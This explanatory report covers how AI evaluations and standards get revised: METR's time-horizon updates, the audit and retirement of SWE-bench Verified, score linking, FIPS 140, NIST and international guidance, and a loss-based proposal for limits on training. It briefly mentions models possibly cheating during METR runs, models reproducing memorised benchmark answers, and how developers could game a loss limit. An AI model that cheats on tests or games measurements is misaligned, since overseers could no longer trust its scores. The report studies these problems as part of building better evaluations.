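| Collect human reference scores | Pay programmers to attempt the new tasks | Find out how much force human bodies can stand |
| Rerun older systems | Pay for the runs, if the models still exist | Crash more cars |
| Link old and new scores | Run some models on both versions | Crash some car models with both dummies |
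| Reach agreement | Persuade developers and other institutes | Persuade carmakers and other agencies |
| Change laws and contracts | Reset any pass mark | Reset the legal injury limits |
| Retrain or re-accredit testers | Teach the new procedure | Teach the new procedure |

The institute has a large advantage in the first job, because copying files costs nothing. Rerunning a test is also cheaper, because it doesn't destroy the model. Software helps somewhat with validation and linking, which need many runs, but hardly at all with the last three jobs.

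Changing a legal limit can be hard even when everyone agrees that the new test is better. Suppose a country taxes cars by the carbon dioxide they emit in a laboratory driving test, and engineers design a more realistic test with faster driving. A car that emitted 120 grams per kilometre on the old test emits 145 on the new one. If the lowest tax band ends at 130, buyers will pay more for the same car, so the government has to redraw the bands before it can use the better test. A 60 percent pass mark on the repair test would cause the same problem.

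Even the first job requires somebody to think of good tasks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, asked models to design new evaluations and had its researchers score the designs. The staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. This may soon change, because METR rated the designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

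### The price of running models and of paying people

Running an agent through a test can cost less than a dollar or more than two thousand. *CFAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of financial work in the construction industry, has 40 tasks that each model attempts five times. A full run costs $0.78 to $2.98 for an open model and an estimated $35 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 or $57 for Claude Opus 4.8, or more if the model reasons at length. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, gives prices for longer tasks, taken from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard:

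| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median price of a run | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline | Customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| GAIA | General research and assistance | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SWE-bench Verified (short version) | Repairs to real software | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| Online Mind2Web | Using websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |

Testing one agent on all seven of the benchmarks that Ndzomga prices costs about $800. If a revision changed all seven and the maintainers wanted new scores for 30 older agents, the runs would cost about $24,000, or $120,000 with five runs each to average out the noise. That is easily affordable for a government but not for many university groups. *EarlyEval* (2026) describes a similar expense during development, where a team may need dozens of runs and a single pass through the full SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred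 dollars.

Maintainers can save money by rerunning only some of the tasks. Ndzomga proposes keeping tasks that were solved in 30 to 70 percent of past attempts, because tasks that nearly all agents pass or fail do little to show which agent is better. This cuts the number of tasks by 44 to 70 percent and still gives nearly the same ranking. When the agents used unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods still put about 90 percent of pairs in the right order, but they predicted scores much less accurately. A regulator with a pass mark needs the score, so it can't save as much as a buyer choosing between two agents, who may need only the order.

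Collecting human reference scores can cost far more than rerunning the agents. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its human testers are professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average. If such testers cost $100 an hour and three of them attempt each task, a one-hour task would cost $300 and a 40-hour task would cost $12,000. Fifty of the 40-hour tasks would cost $600,000, which is 25 times the cost of rerunning 30 agents once, and some of the attempts would fail. This cost keeps rising because better models need longer tasks to challenge them.

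It may also become harder to find people willing to work without AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a study that compared software developers' speed with and without AI tools. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed up that work. Anyone timing skilled programmers without AI to set a benchmark's reference times could meet the same reluctance, though that wasn't this study's purpose.

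### How METR revised its time horizon

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50 percent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is likely to succeed half the time. METR fits a curve to each model's results:

Chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

Here *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of succeeding at a half-hour task, 50 percent at a two-hour task and 20 percent at an eight-hour task.

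This design makes revision easier, because human time links the versions. METR can add a 20-hour task without inventing a new scale, as long as it knows that the task takes a person about 20 hours. In January 2026 it released version 1.1, with a larger set of tasks. The estimates for older models changed:

| Model | Released | First version | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 minutes | 11 minutes |
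| o1-preview | September 2024 | 22 minutes | 19 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 18 minutes | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |

Among models tested on both versions, the estimates fell for all those from before 2025 and rose for all later ones. GPT-5's time horizon was about 6 times as long as o1-preview's on the old version and about 11 times as long on the new one. This made progress between the two look much faster, although neither model had changed. The new estimates for strong models are probably better because they draw on more long tasks, but anyone who had built a forecast on the old numbers had to redo it.

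METR made a different kind of revision in March, when it removed a penalty on steep curves from its statistical program. The penalty had made every curve a little too shallow (METR, 2026). Removing it cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent and had less effect on earlier ones. The revision cost very little because METR had kept the result of every attempt and could recalculate the estimates without running a model or hiring anybody.

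METR also publishes its data and analysis code, so outsiders can try revisions. ErnestScribbler (2026) used AI to write practically all the code for one, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but their doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those that take 30. A tenfold increase in time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a more basic revision might have to change the scale itself.

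Better analysis couldn't make up for a shortage of long tasks. In its progress report for December to February, METR described even the enlarged set as nearly saturated. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses. By METR's analysis, 80 percent of such guesses fall within a factor of four of the true time, so a task listed at 16 hours might take 4.

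With so few long tasks, small choices had large effects. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7. In another check, METR changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to a success. The model's time horizon fell to 9 hours, because the fitted curve no longer had to account for a few odd failures on easy tasks. A measure that can fall when a model does better needs revising. Adding more long tasks, along with measurements of how long they take humans, would help most.

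In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its next big update came on November 20. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that they "are getting harder to measure", introduced much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, Newsroom America reports. So METR took more than six months after the warning to update its test, even though it was a small organization that owned the test, knew its main weakness and needed nobody's permission.

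Even testing one new model takes METR at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 runs could in theory finish in a day, but software breaks, some tasks need repair, and several people have to check the runs in which the model may have cheated.

### Retiring SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified shows how much human checking a software test can need. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, took its tasks from real bugs that programmers had reported and fixed in open-source software. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these tasks and kept 500. Three engineers judged each task separately, making about 5,100 reviews in total. Developers then widely used these 500 tasks to show how good their new models were.

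OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, 18 months after releasing the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they found. The reviewers concluded that 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 percent) had serious faults.

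Some of the grading scripts failed solutions that lacked details the instructions never mentioned, such as a function named `get_annotation`. Others tested for work beyond what the task described. For example, one task described a single fault, but its script came from a repair that had fixed three.

The 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose tasks that its model had trouble with. Even if the other 362 tasks were sound, the 82 faulty ones would make up 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that solved every sound task and none of the faulty ones would score about 84 percent, and the best published score was already 80.9. Three people reviewed each task in 2024 and still missed many faults, so validating the test once was not enough.

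OpenAI also found signs that models had been trained on the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors had considered almost impossible. When OpenAI probed GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each reproduced details of some tasks or their official solutions. A new version of the test needed new tasks, because repairing the grading scripts would not have removed the answers from models already released.

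OpenAI could announce its decision in a blog post because the benchmark had no legal force, but it could not retire the benchmark for anyone else. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page calls the benchmark "flawed" but still describes how the organization runs it, on 484 of the 500 tasks and with a scaffold that it upgraded in February 2026. *EarlyEval* used the benchmark in September. That can be reasonable, because a study of how to make testing cheaper needs a well-known set of tasks more than a perfect one. SWE-bench Pro, the replacement that OpenAI recommended, has also drawn serious criticism, so a laboratory that switched at once may have to switch again.

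### A worked example of score linking

When a test changes, score linking can save the old results. Suppose the old and new versions of the repair test each have 2,000 programs, and five models have taken both:

| Model | Old score | New score | New score predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 12 | 11.4 |
| B | 30 | 17 | 18.2 |
| C | 40 | 26 | 25.0 |
| D | 50 | 31 | 31.8 |
| E | 60 | 39 | 38.6 |

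The straight line that fits these results best is:

New score = 0.68 × old score − 2.2

A sixth model, which its developer has withdrawn, scored 45 on the old version. The line predicts a score of 0.68 × 45 − 2.2, or 28.4, on the new one. The 95 percent margin is about 4 points either way, which is precise enough to plot the model on a chart of progress.

The margin is this small only because each version has so many programs. With 50 programs each, the five models' results would scatter much further from the line by chance, and the margin would typically be about 27 points. The sixth model could then have almost any score from 1 to 55. Many agent benchmarks are small, and linking two small benchmarks through five models is nearly useless.

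Now suppose the developers of A, B and C have also withdrawn their models, so only D and E can take the new version. Two points always lie exactly on a line, so the institute can't tell how wrong the line might be. This line gives model A a new score of 7, when it would have scored 12. The institute would understate how good the early models were and so exaggerate progress since then.

Old models also disappear in less obvious ways. Kapoor and colleagues found that some companies replace the model behind a name without telling users, so a team that reruns a model under the same name could link scores from two different models. They also report that OpenAI removed a setting from two of its models, which broke several scaffolds. METR's version 1.1 has no estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a trend that starts with those models has to join results from two versions.

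Linking fails completely if the new version measures something else. Suppose the new repair test omits the statement that a program has a flaw, so models have to detect the flaw themselves. Models A to E now score 30, 12, 25, 41 and 17. The calculation still produces a line, but it is almost flat and gives every old model a score between 24 and 26. The five pairs of scores would show that the old scores don't predict the new ability, but someone who saw only the converted scores might conclude that the old models were all equally good.

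Training on the old test causes a subtler error. Suppose a model scored 60 on the old version because its developer had trained it on the programs, and it would score only 25 on the new one. The line, based on five models that weren't trained on the programs, would convert its 60 to 39. This is a risk when converting scores from SWE-bench Verified, because the models may have been trained on different numbers of its answers.

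METR's move towards open-ended tasks raises a similar question. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI's models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original set, and that people disagree about why. If the two kinds of task need different abilities, a model could improve quickly at one and slowly at the other, and a single trend line would depend on the mix of tasks in the test. The time people take may not be a reliable link between them. In *CFAgentBench*, some of the tasks that people finish fastest were the hardest for agents, although it has too few tasks of each kind to show how general this is.

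### When the software test is official

The American and Canadian governments buy encryption products that have passed an official test. These products, called cryptographic modules, can be software or hardware. An approved laboratory tests each module against a standard called FIPS 140, and a validation programme at NIST reviews the laboratory's report and issues a certificate. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort* says that few of the major technical requirements changed between versions 2 and 3 of the standard, so the transition makes it unusually easy to distinguish how fast institutions adapt from how fast code can be changed.

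| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2001 | NIST published FIPS 140-2 |
| March 2019 | The US Secretary of Commerce approved FIPS 140-3 |
| July 2020 | The examination for testers began to cover the new version |
| September 2020 | NIST began accepting products for testing under the new version |
| April 2022 | NIST stopped accepting new products under the old version |
| September 2026 | The remaining old certificates lost their active status |

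The 2001 date comes from the security firm Encryption Consulting. Almost 18 years passed between the two versions, and the new one was already partly old when it came out, because it refers to a 2012 international standard for its requirements and a 2017 one for the tests.

After the approval, another 18 months passed before anyone could submit a product. NIST first had to write supporting documents and a new management manual and update the examination for testers. Using the decision example's numbers, a delay that long would have been enough to make early standardization a mistake if there were even odds that the first method was unsound.

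NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page already reported a "significant backlog" of reviews in September 2020, and NIST explained that its reviewers were also needed to prepare the new process. The backlog remained in July 2026, two months before the old certificates expired, when FedRAMP, the US programme that approves cloud services for government use, counted 285 modules under review and another 234 in laboratory testing. According to NIST's *Modules In Process List*, a laboratory pays a fee, and NIST then assigns the report to a reviewer as resources become available. Laboratories and manufacturers can also cause delays.

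While a cloud company's new module waited in the backlog, the company could keep using the old one or switch to the new one before it was certified. FedRAMP told companies to record either choice as an open vulnerability.

Only part of those seven years was delay. Old certificates were valid for five years, so NIST had planned a long overlap, without which agencies would have had very few products to choose from. Careful review of encryption is also worth waiting for. An official AI test would probably have a shorter queue, since few companies build the most advanced models. But those companies release new models every few months, so a five-year overlap would be far too long. If a government required a certificate for each model, it would need much faster reviewers than NIST's, or the test would be out of date before most models had passed it.

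### How often should a test change?

In *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems*, Laura Weidinger and colleagues call for repeated refinement of AI metrics, in contrast to the present habit of releasing fixed benchmarks that everyone expects to be obsolete within months. In their example, monitoring shows that AI-written code works but that users often misunderstand it, so the testers add a check of how easy the code is to read. The new test would be better because the testers had learned from the old one, which doesn't happen when a team just publishes harder questions.

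But this kind of refinement also changes what the test measures. A model whose code works very well but is unreadable would drop in the ranking without getting any worse. Weidinger and colleagues describe the same kind of change in road safety, where European regulators widened the definition of a safe car to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. A car that protected only its passengers then looked less safe. Such a change can be well worth making, but no formula can convert the old scores to the new measure, because nobody had measured the new part. The testers could publish a separate score for each part, so that at least the older trend continues.

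Frequent revision also makes long-term trends less precise when the construct stays the same. Suppose each link between versions adds an independent error of 2 points. If an institute revises its test every year, it needs nine links to compare this year's models with those of nine years ago, and the error grows to 2 × √9, or 6 points. If it revises every three years, it needs three links and the error is about 3.5 points. But every good model could master the test within those three years, so the right interval depends on whether people mainly want to compare today's models or follow progress over a decade.

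The need for frequent revision weakens the argument that software tests are safe to standardize early because they are cheap to change. Suppose a new crash-test dummy costs $30 million to introduce and lasts 15 years, while a new version of an AI test costs $1 million and lasts six months. Each costs $2 million a year. METR's version 1.1 was nearly saturated within a few months of its release, so six months is a plausible guess for a test of the strongest models.

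The argument does hold for some tests. If a benchmark has automatic grading, no human reference scores and no pass mark, its maintainers can replace it quickly, and they can easily correct a mistake in the analysis if they have saved the results. But METR and OpenAI could act quickly partly because each could decide for itself. A common standard deliberately removes that freedom, since results stay comparable only if nobody changes the test alone. The fastest revisions in AI are therefore poor evidence of how fast an agreed standard would change. FIPS 140 is probably a better guide for a test that governments require, though a pessimistic one.

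Standard-writers can make a test easier to revise before the first revision. They can require laboratories to keep every response, so that a new grading rule can be applied without running the models again. They can put the pass mark in a separate document, so that a better test doesn't have to wait for a new law, although somebody would still have to reset the mark. They can also store copies of a few open models at different levels of ability and run them on every version of the test. Nobody can withdraw or secretly replace a stored copy, which solves the problem of the missing models A, B and C. But if the strongest models are available only through their developers, the scores that matter most for safety will be the hardest to link between versions.

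## What standard-writers have fixed so far and what they have left open

Governments have been cautious about standardizing the parts of an evaluation that are hardest to revise. The guidance they published in 2026 mostly defines terms, lists what testers should record and describes careful ways to run a test. It usually leaves testers to choose their own test items and decide what score is good enough. OpenAI's chief scientist made the boldest proposal of the year, asking AI developers to adopt a common measure of their models and agree on limits that no model should cross until people can monitor AI better.

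### How NIST decided which topics were ready

In its 2024 plan, NIST sorted topics for AI standards into three tiers:

| Tier | Examples | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready | Terminology, test methods and metrics, security, training-data practices | Some sub-topics need more research |
| Needed, but not yet mature | Measuring energy use, checking that products comply with a standard, test datasets | Missing science for some topics, and for others a missing standard that has to come first |
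| Needed, but a long way off | Explaining how AI systems reach decisions, arranging how people and AI make decisions together | Basic research |

NIST judged topics by four criteria: whether experts saw a clear need for an international standard, whether worldwide participation would improve it, whether having it soon would make it more useful, and whether enough scientific work existed. Only the last is about the science, and a topic could enter the top tier if the science was strong enough for just one of its sub-topics. A topic labeled "ready" may therefore include sub-topics that don't yet have enough science to support a standard. NIST acknowledged that it had applied the criteria qualitatively and that the field needed a more rigorous way to judge readiness.

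NIST labeled the topic of test methods "ready," but thought parts of it needed more research. It considered the groundwork to be in place for tests of bias and for methods that apply to many kinds of test, such as ways to demonstrate construct validity. It wanted more research on red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, and on how AI affects people in realistic settings. It also wanted more on how to measure whether safeguards work, and on which tests suit certain risks, including risks to safety. These less developed areas cover much of what a government would want to know about a dangerous model.

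Even construct validity looks less ready to standardize than NIST suggested. The plan named two pieces of work as examples of research that standards on test methods could build on. One was NIST's own AI 200-2, which was still unpublished, and a public draft with that number came out two years later, in August 2026. Keller, Steed and Bergman, from NIST's AI centre, still list how to develop construct validity as an open question. A standard can reasonably require testers to argue that their test measures its construct, but it can't yet specify how much evidence is enough.

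NIST put test datasets in the middle tier because laboratories have to agree on what to test and how to test it before they can agree on a dataset. In the repair test, they can't sensibly choose 200 programs until they have decided whether the task includes finding the flaw.

The plan mostly treats benchmarks as tools for carrying out a standard, although it allows that some of these tools may be standards themselves. The distinction matters when a regulator wants to turn an evaluation into a rule. A standard might require that a model's repairs leave a program safe, and the repair test would be one way to check. If the rule instead requires a score of 60 percent on the repair test, any fault in the test becomes a fault in the rule. NIST prefers standards that state an outcome and let companies decide how to reach it, but such standards need metrics that people can trust. Where those metrics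 are missing, NIST considers standards for managing risk especially important, since an organization can follow them without a reliable score.

NIST warns about standards that get ahead of the science partly because they may not be adopted. It expects organizations to take up a voluntary standard if they find it useful, so one with weak foundations is less likely to spread. Critics who fear lock-in worry that people will use a weak standard anyway. BLEU is evidence for their view, because translation researchers kept using it long after they knew its faults. NIST's reasoning probably applies better to documents that take effort to follow than to scores that everyone already reports.

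In 2025 NIST released an outline for a "zero draft" on AI testing, an early text meant to speed up the work of standards bodies. The outline proposed a broad framework, alongside existing and future ISO/IEC standards, to help people design suitable tests for their own systems. It did not propose a standard test. The 2026 guidance mostly took the same approach.

### A draft for automated benchmarks

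NIST's January 2026 draft, AI 800-2, covers benchmark evaluations that are run and scored automatically, for language models and agents. It is voluntary, and NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at organizations that test AI. It has a glossary and three sections, on choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes many of the draft's practices. Under the draft, evaluators should state what they want to learn, record their settings, look for bugs, calculate the uncertainty and limit their claims to what the results support. They should also consider publishing the result for each item as well as the average. When they design the procedure, they have to weigh comparability, external validity, cost and how much effort to put into getting a model's best performance.

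These aims can conflict, most obviously when testers choose between one prompt for every model and the best prompt for each. A stricter document would have required the same prompt for all.

The draft also labels some practices as "emerging", including releasing full transcripts and measuring a model's worst behaviour. NIST asked readers which practices were emerging and which were already established. The labels are useful because a purchasing department that copies the document into a contract can see which parts may soon change and leave them out.

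### What the international guide leaves out

In July the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) published its guide for outside organizations that test models. It builds on the NIST draft but covers less. It assumes that the tester will use an existing test, and it leaves out several kinds of evaluation:

| Left out | What it involves | Other guidance that NAAIMES mentions |
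|---|---|---|
| Agent tests | Seeing how well a model uses tools and completes long tasks | NIST's draft, a METR protocol and two research papers |
| Behavioural tendencies | Measuring how likely a model is to act in a certain way | None |
| Uplift studies | Finding out whether AI helps people more than, say, an internet search | Suggestions from RAND, a research organization |
| Red-teaming | Probing a system for weaknesses | None |
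| Expert assessment | Having specialists judge whether a model works at a professional level | None |
| Open-world evaluations | An emerging field | One 2026 paper |

NAAIMES says that it may cover these areas later and that many of its practices already apply to agents. But the guide leaves out some of the hardest safety questions, so a tester could follow all of it and still learn nothing about whether a model would deceive its user or help a beginner make a weapon.

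The guide also excludes the interpretation of results. This is odd because it tells evaluators to consider construct validity, which nobody can judge without interpreting a score. The guide helps testers choose and justify a test beforehand, but it doesn't help a government decide what to do when a model scores, say, 40 percent.

NAAIMES is more specific about procedure. Testers should keep complete logs and record the model version, the company that hosted the model and the exact version of the test code. They should number each version of a test so that readers can see whether a change was a small correction or a new design. If a language model grades the answers, they should check a representative sample of its grades against human judgments. NAAIMES also calls it best practice to have the plan reviewed and approved before starting work on the model.

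Such rules rarely stop anyone from inventing a better test, but some have drawbacks. For the repair test, the institute followed a rule of thumb that uses most of the items to tune the prompt. If testers keep a quarter of the items for the final score, the margin of error is twice as large as with the whole set. NAAIMES notes that the number of items usually matters more than the percentage. With 10,000 items, a tester could tune on a few hundred and keep nearly all the rest for the final score.

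Another piece of advice is too weak to work. To catch a model that its host is running badly, NAAIMES tells evaluators to try the exploratory items and compare the result with published scores, but it suggests using only two to five of these items. Suppose the published score is 80 percent and the tester uses five items. A model that is running properly will get three or fewer right about 26 percent of the time. A badly run model whose true score has fallen to 60 percent will still get four or five right about 34 percent of the time. The check would catch a server that returns empty answers, but not much else. A standard can spread this kind of mistake, which is easy to fix while the document is still only guidance.

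NAAIMES deliberately leaves open which practices an organization with little money should put first, and whether a cheaper version of a test counts as good practice. It also warns that automating grading can push testers towards abilities that a machine can easily score. Official guidance carries a similar risk. NIST and NAAIMES both began with automated benchmarks, partly because organizations can run them with limited resources. If guidance for other methods takes years, testers may choose automated benchmarks because those have official instructions.

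### Build your own test, or take NIST's

The August draft of AI 200-2 moves further from a common test. It gives organizations a four-stage method for building their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests", according to the American National Standards Institute's notice *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). NIST calls the result a TEVV-Athlon, after its abbreviation for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. A system goes through several events, each producing data on the concepts the organization wants to measure.

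The framework standardizes how people design a test. A hospital could use it to test how well an AI system summarizes its patients' records, and a bank could test how well one answers questions about loans. Each would probably learn more about its own needs than it could from a public benchmark. But most of the comparability between results is lost, because if two hospitals build different tests, a system's score of 80 percent at one is a poor guide to its score at the other.

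NIST took the opposite approach in a programme it announced on July 27. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST will supply "common data, metrics and scoring" and keep the test data hidden from developers. The programme starts with models that handle both images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video. NIST fixes the test items and the scoring, as it did in the TREC search competitions.

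Hiding the data makes it much harder for developers to train on the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys for errors, so NIST has to do that itself. The risk of lock-in seems small as long as the programme covers only a few narrow subjects and nobody needs a certain score to sell a product. Both approaches are useful, since comparing ten models requires a common test, while deciding whether to trust one model with a particular job requires a test that resembles the job.

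### Why uplift studies need a common procedure

On November 24, NIST's AI centre released SP 2400-801, a draft on evaluating uplift, a subject that NAAIMES had left out. Uplift is how much AI increases what people can do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on the draft until February 22. SI is short for "super intelligence", a term that also appears in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

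The case for agreeing early on how to run a test is stronger for uplift studies than for most benchmarks, because uplift studies need many human participants. Suppose 5 percent of beginners can complete a laboratory procedure without AI and 10 percent can with it. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of significance, a trial would need about 435 people in each group. Few institutes could train and supervise 870 beginners. Six institutes could each take 145 and pool the results, but only if they agreed beforehand on the training, the time limit and what counts as completing the procedure.

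If they chose badly, all six would make the same mistake, and repeating the study would be expensive. They could reduce this risk by recording which steps participants completed as well as whether they finished. In the 2026 laboratory trial with beginners, only the intermediate steps showed a benefit from AI, and a rule that every study report just the main outcome would have hidden it.

### Should a standard measure reliability as well?

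The Princeton researchers praised the structure of AI 800-2 but thought it put too little emphasis on reliability. Most benchmarks report accuracy, the share of tasks that a system gets right. Someone who lets an agent handle refunds also needs to know whether it will behave the same way tomorrow and how much damage it does when it fails.

A Princeton University team divides an agent's reliability into four parts: consistency between runs, robustness to small changes, ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. The team tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 12 measures in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy rose steadily but overall reliability improved only slightly. Agents often handled server faults but failed when someone reworded an instruction. Most couldn't predict which tasks they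 would get right.

The team therefore wants NIST to make reliability a basic principle of test design. Evaluators would run each task several times, vary the wording and conditions, and ask the agent how confident it is. The team ran each task five times, which makes a test about five times as expensive before any changes to the wording or conditions.

It is less clear that NIST should standardize the 12 measures now. The researchers call their findings preliminary and based on a limited set of benchmarks. They also found that wrong answer keys distort some measures of reliability more than they distort accuracy. Suppose an agent is 95 percent confident in every answer and is right 95 percent of the time. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, its measured accuracy falls to about 86 percent, which is a moderate error. But the agent's confidence matched its true accuracy exactly, and it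 now appears overconfident by more than 9 points. When the team removed tasks with known grading errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every agent's score for predicting its own failures improved.

A more cautious rule would require testers to save the result and conditions of every run, along with the agent's stated confidence. Researchers could then calculate any of the 12 measures, or a better one proposed later, without paying for the runs again. The comment also shows why it helps to publish a draft, since the Princeton team identified a large gap within the 60 days NIST gave readers.

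### A common measure from a different direction

In November Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, made a much more ambitious proposal in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He wants developers to compare their models by how well they predict text after pretraining, and to use this measure in shared safety standards. Pretraining is the stage in which a language model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, in a huge collection of documents.

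The measure is called loss. Suppose a test text has *N* tokens, and the model gave the token that actually came next a probability of *p*₁ at the first position, *p*₂ at the second, and so on. Then:

Loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*

Perplexity = e^loss

If a text has three tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, the loss is about 0.77 and the perplexity about 2.15. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens. A perfect prediction would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, so people also call it log-perplexity, and ranking models by either gives the same order.

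Pachocki published figures for OpenAI's models going back to 2022. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the 13 models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

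Pachocki then suggested using the measure to set "common limits". Under his proposal, quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), developers would commit not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the present method of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. At the rate before 2026, loss would have taken almost three years to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, but at the later rate it takes less than five months, which helps explain the urgency.

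Loss has advantages over most benchmarks as a measurement, and they make it more like the ohm than like GPQA. It has an exact formula and needs no grader, and the test text can be almost any length. It also has no ceiling that models reach by answering every question correctly, although no one knows the lowest possible loss.

But two laboratories can still get different numbers for equally good predictions, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a passage a total log probability of −800. If one model's software divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other's into 1,250, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a fixed limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference. Developers would also need to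 use the same text, since OpenAI measures loss on its own private code.

### Anthropic's reply

On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, responded with the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the exchange of data and called loss "an excellent research tool", but listed three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

One is that loss misses what models learn after pretraining. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for solving problems, writing working code and behaving as they want. The Japanese news site oaoage gives some of the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), with scores on a capability index called AECI:

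| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but their capability scores were 15.5 points apart. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, but their scores were 130, 133 and 140. A rule that allowed only models with losses above 0.90 would have permitted o3, the most capable model in the table, and forbidden GPT-4.5, which scored 12 points lower.

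Loss may still track ability fairly well among models with similar later training. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were both released without the long reasoning training that o1 and o3 received, and of these two, the one with the lower loss scored 10 points higher. The capability scores are also imperfect measures of ability. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* describes a similar index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. An index with many tests of the mathematics and programming that reinforcement learning improves most will favour models with a lot of that training. Still, a gap of 15.5 points at the same loss is hard to dismiss as an effect of the choice of tests, because people also used o1 for problems that GPT-4o couldn't solve.

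OpenAI's own data suggest the same thing. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 could do far more. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pachocki had already listed advances outside pretraining as a challenge for the proposal.

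Kaplan also argues, oaoage reports, that developers could change a model's measured loss through their choices in training or in the format of the test. Developers usually want their model to look better than it is on a benchmark, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to make it look worse, which is easy to do. A developer whose model has a loss of 0.69 could make it put 2 percent of its probability on nonsense at every step. Each correct token would get 98 percent of its former probability, and the loss would rise to about 0.71. The model would comply with a rule against losses below 0.70, and the developer could then block the nonsense with a simple filter.

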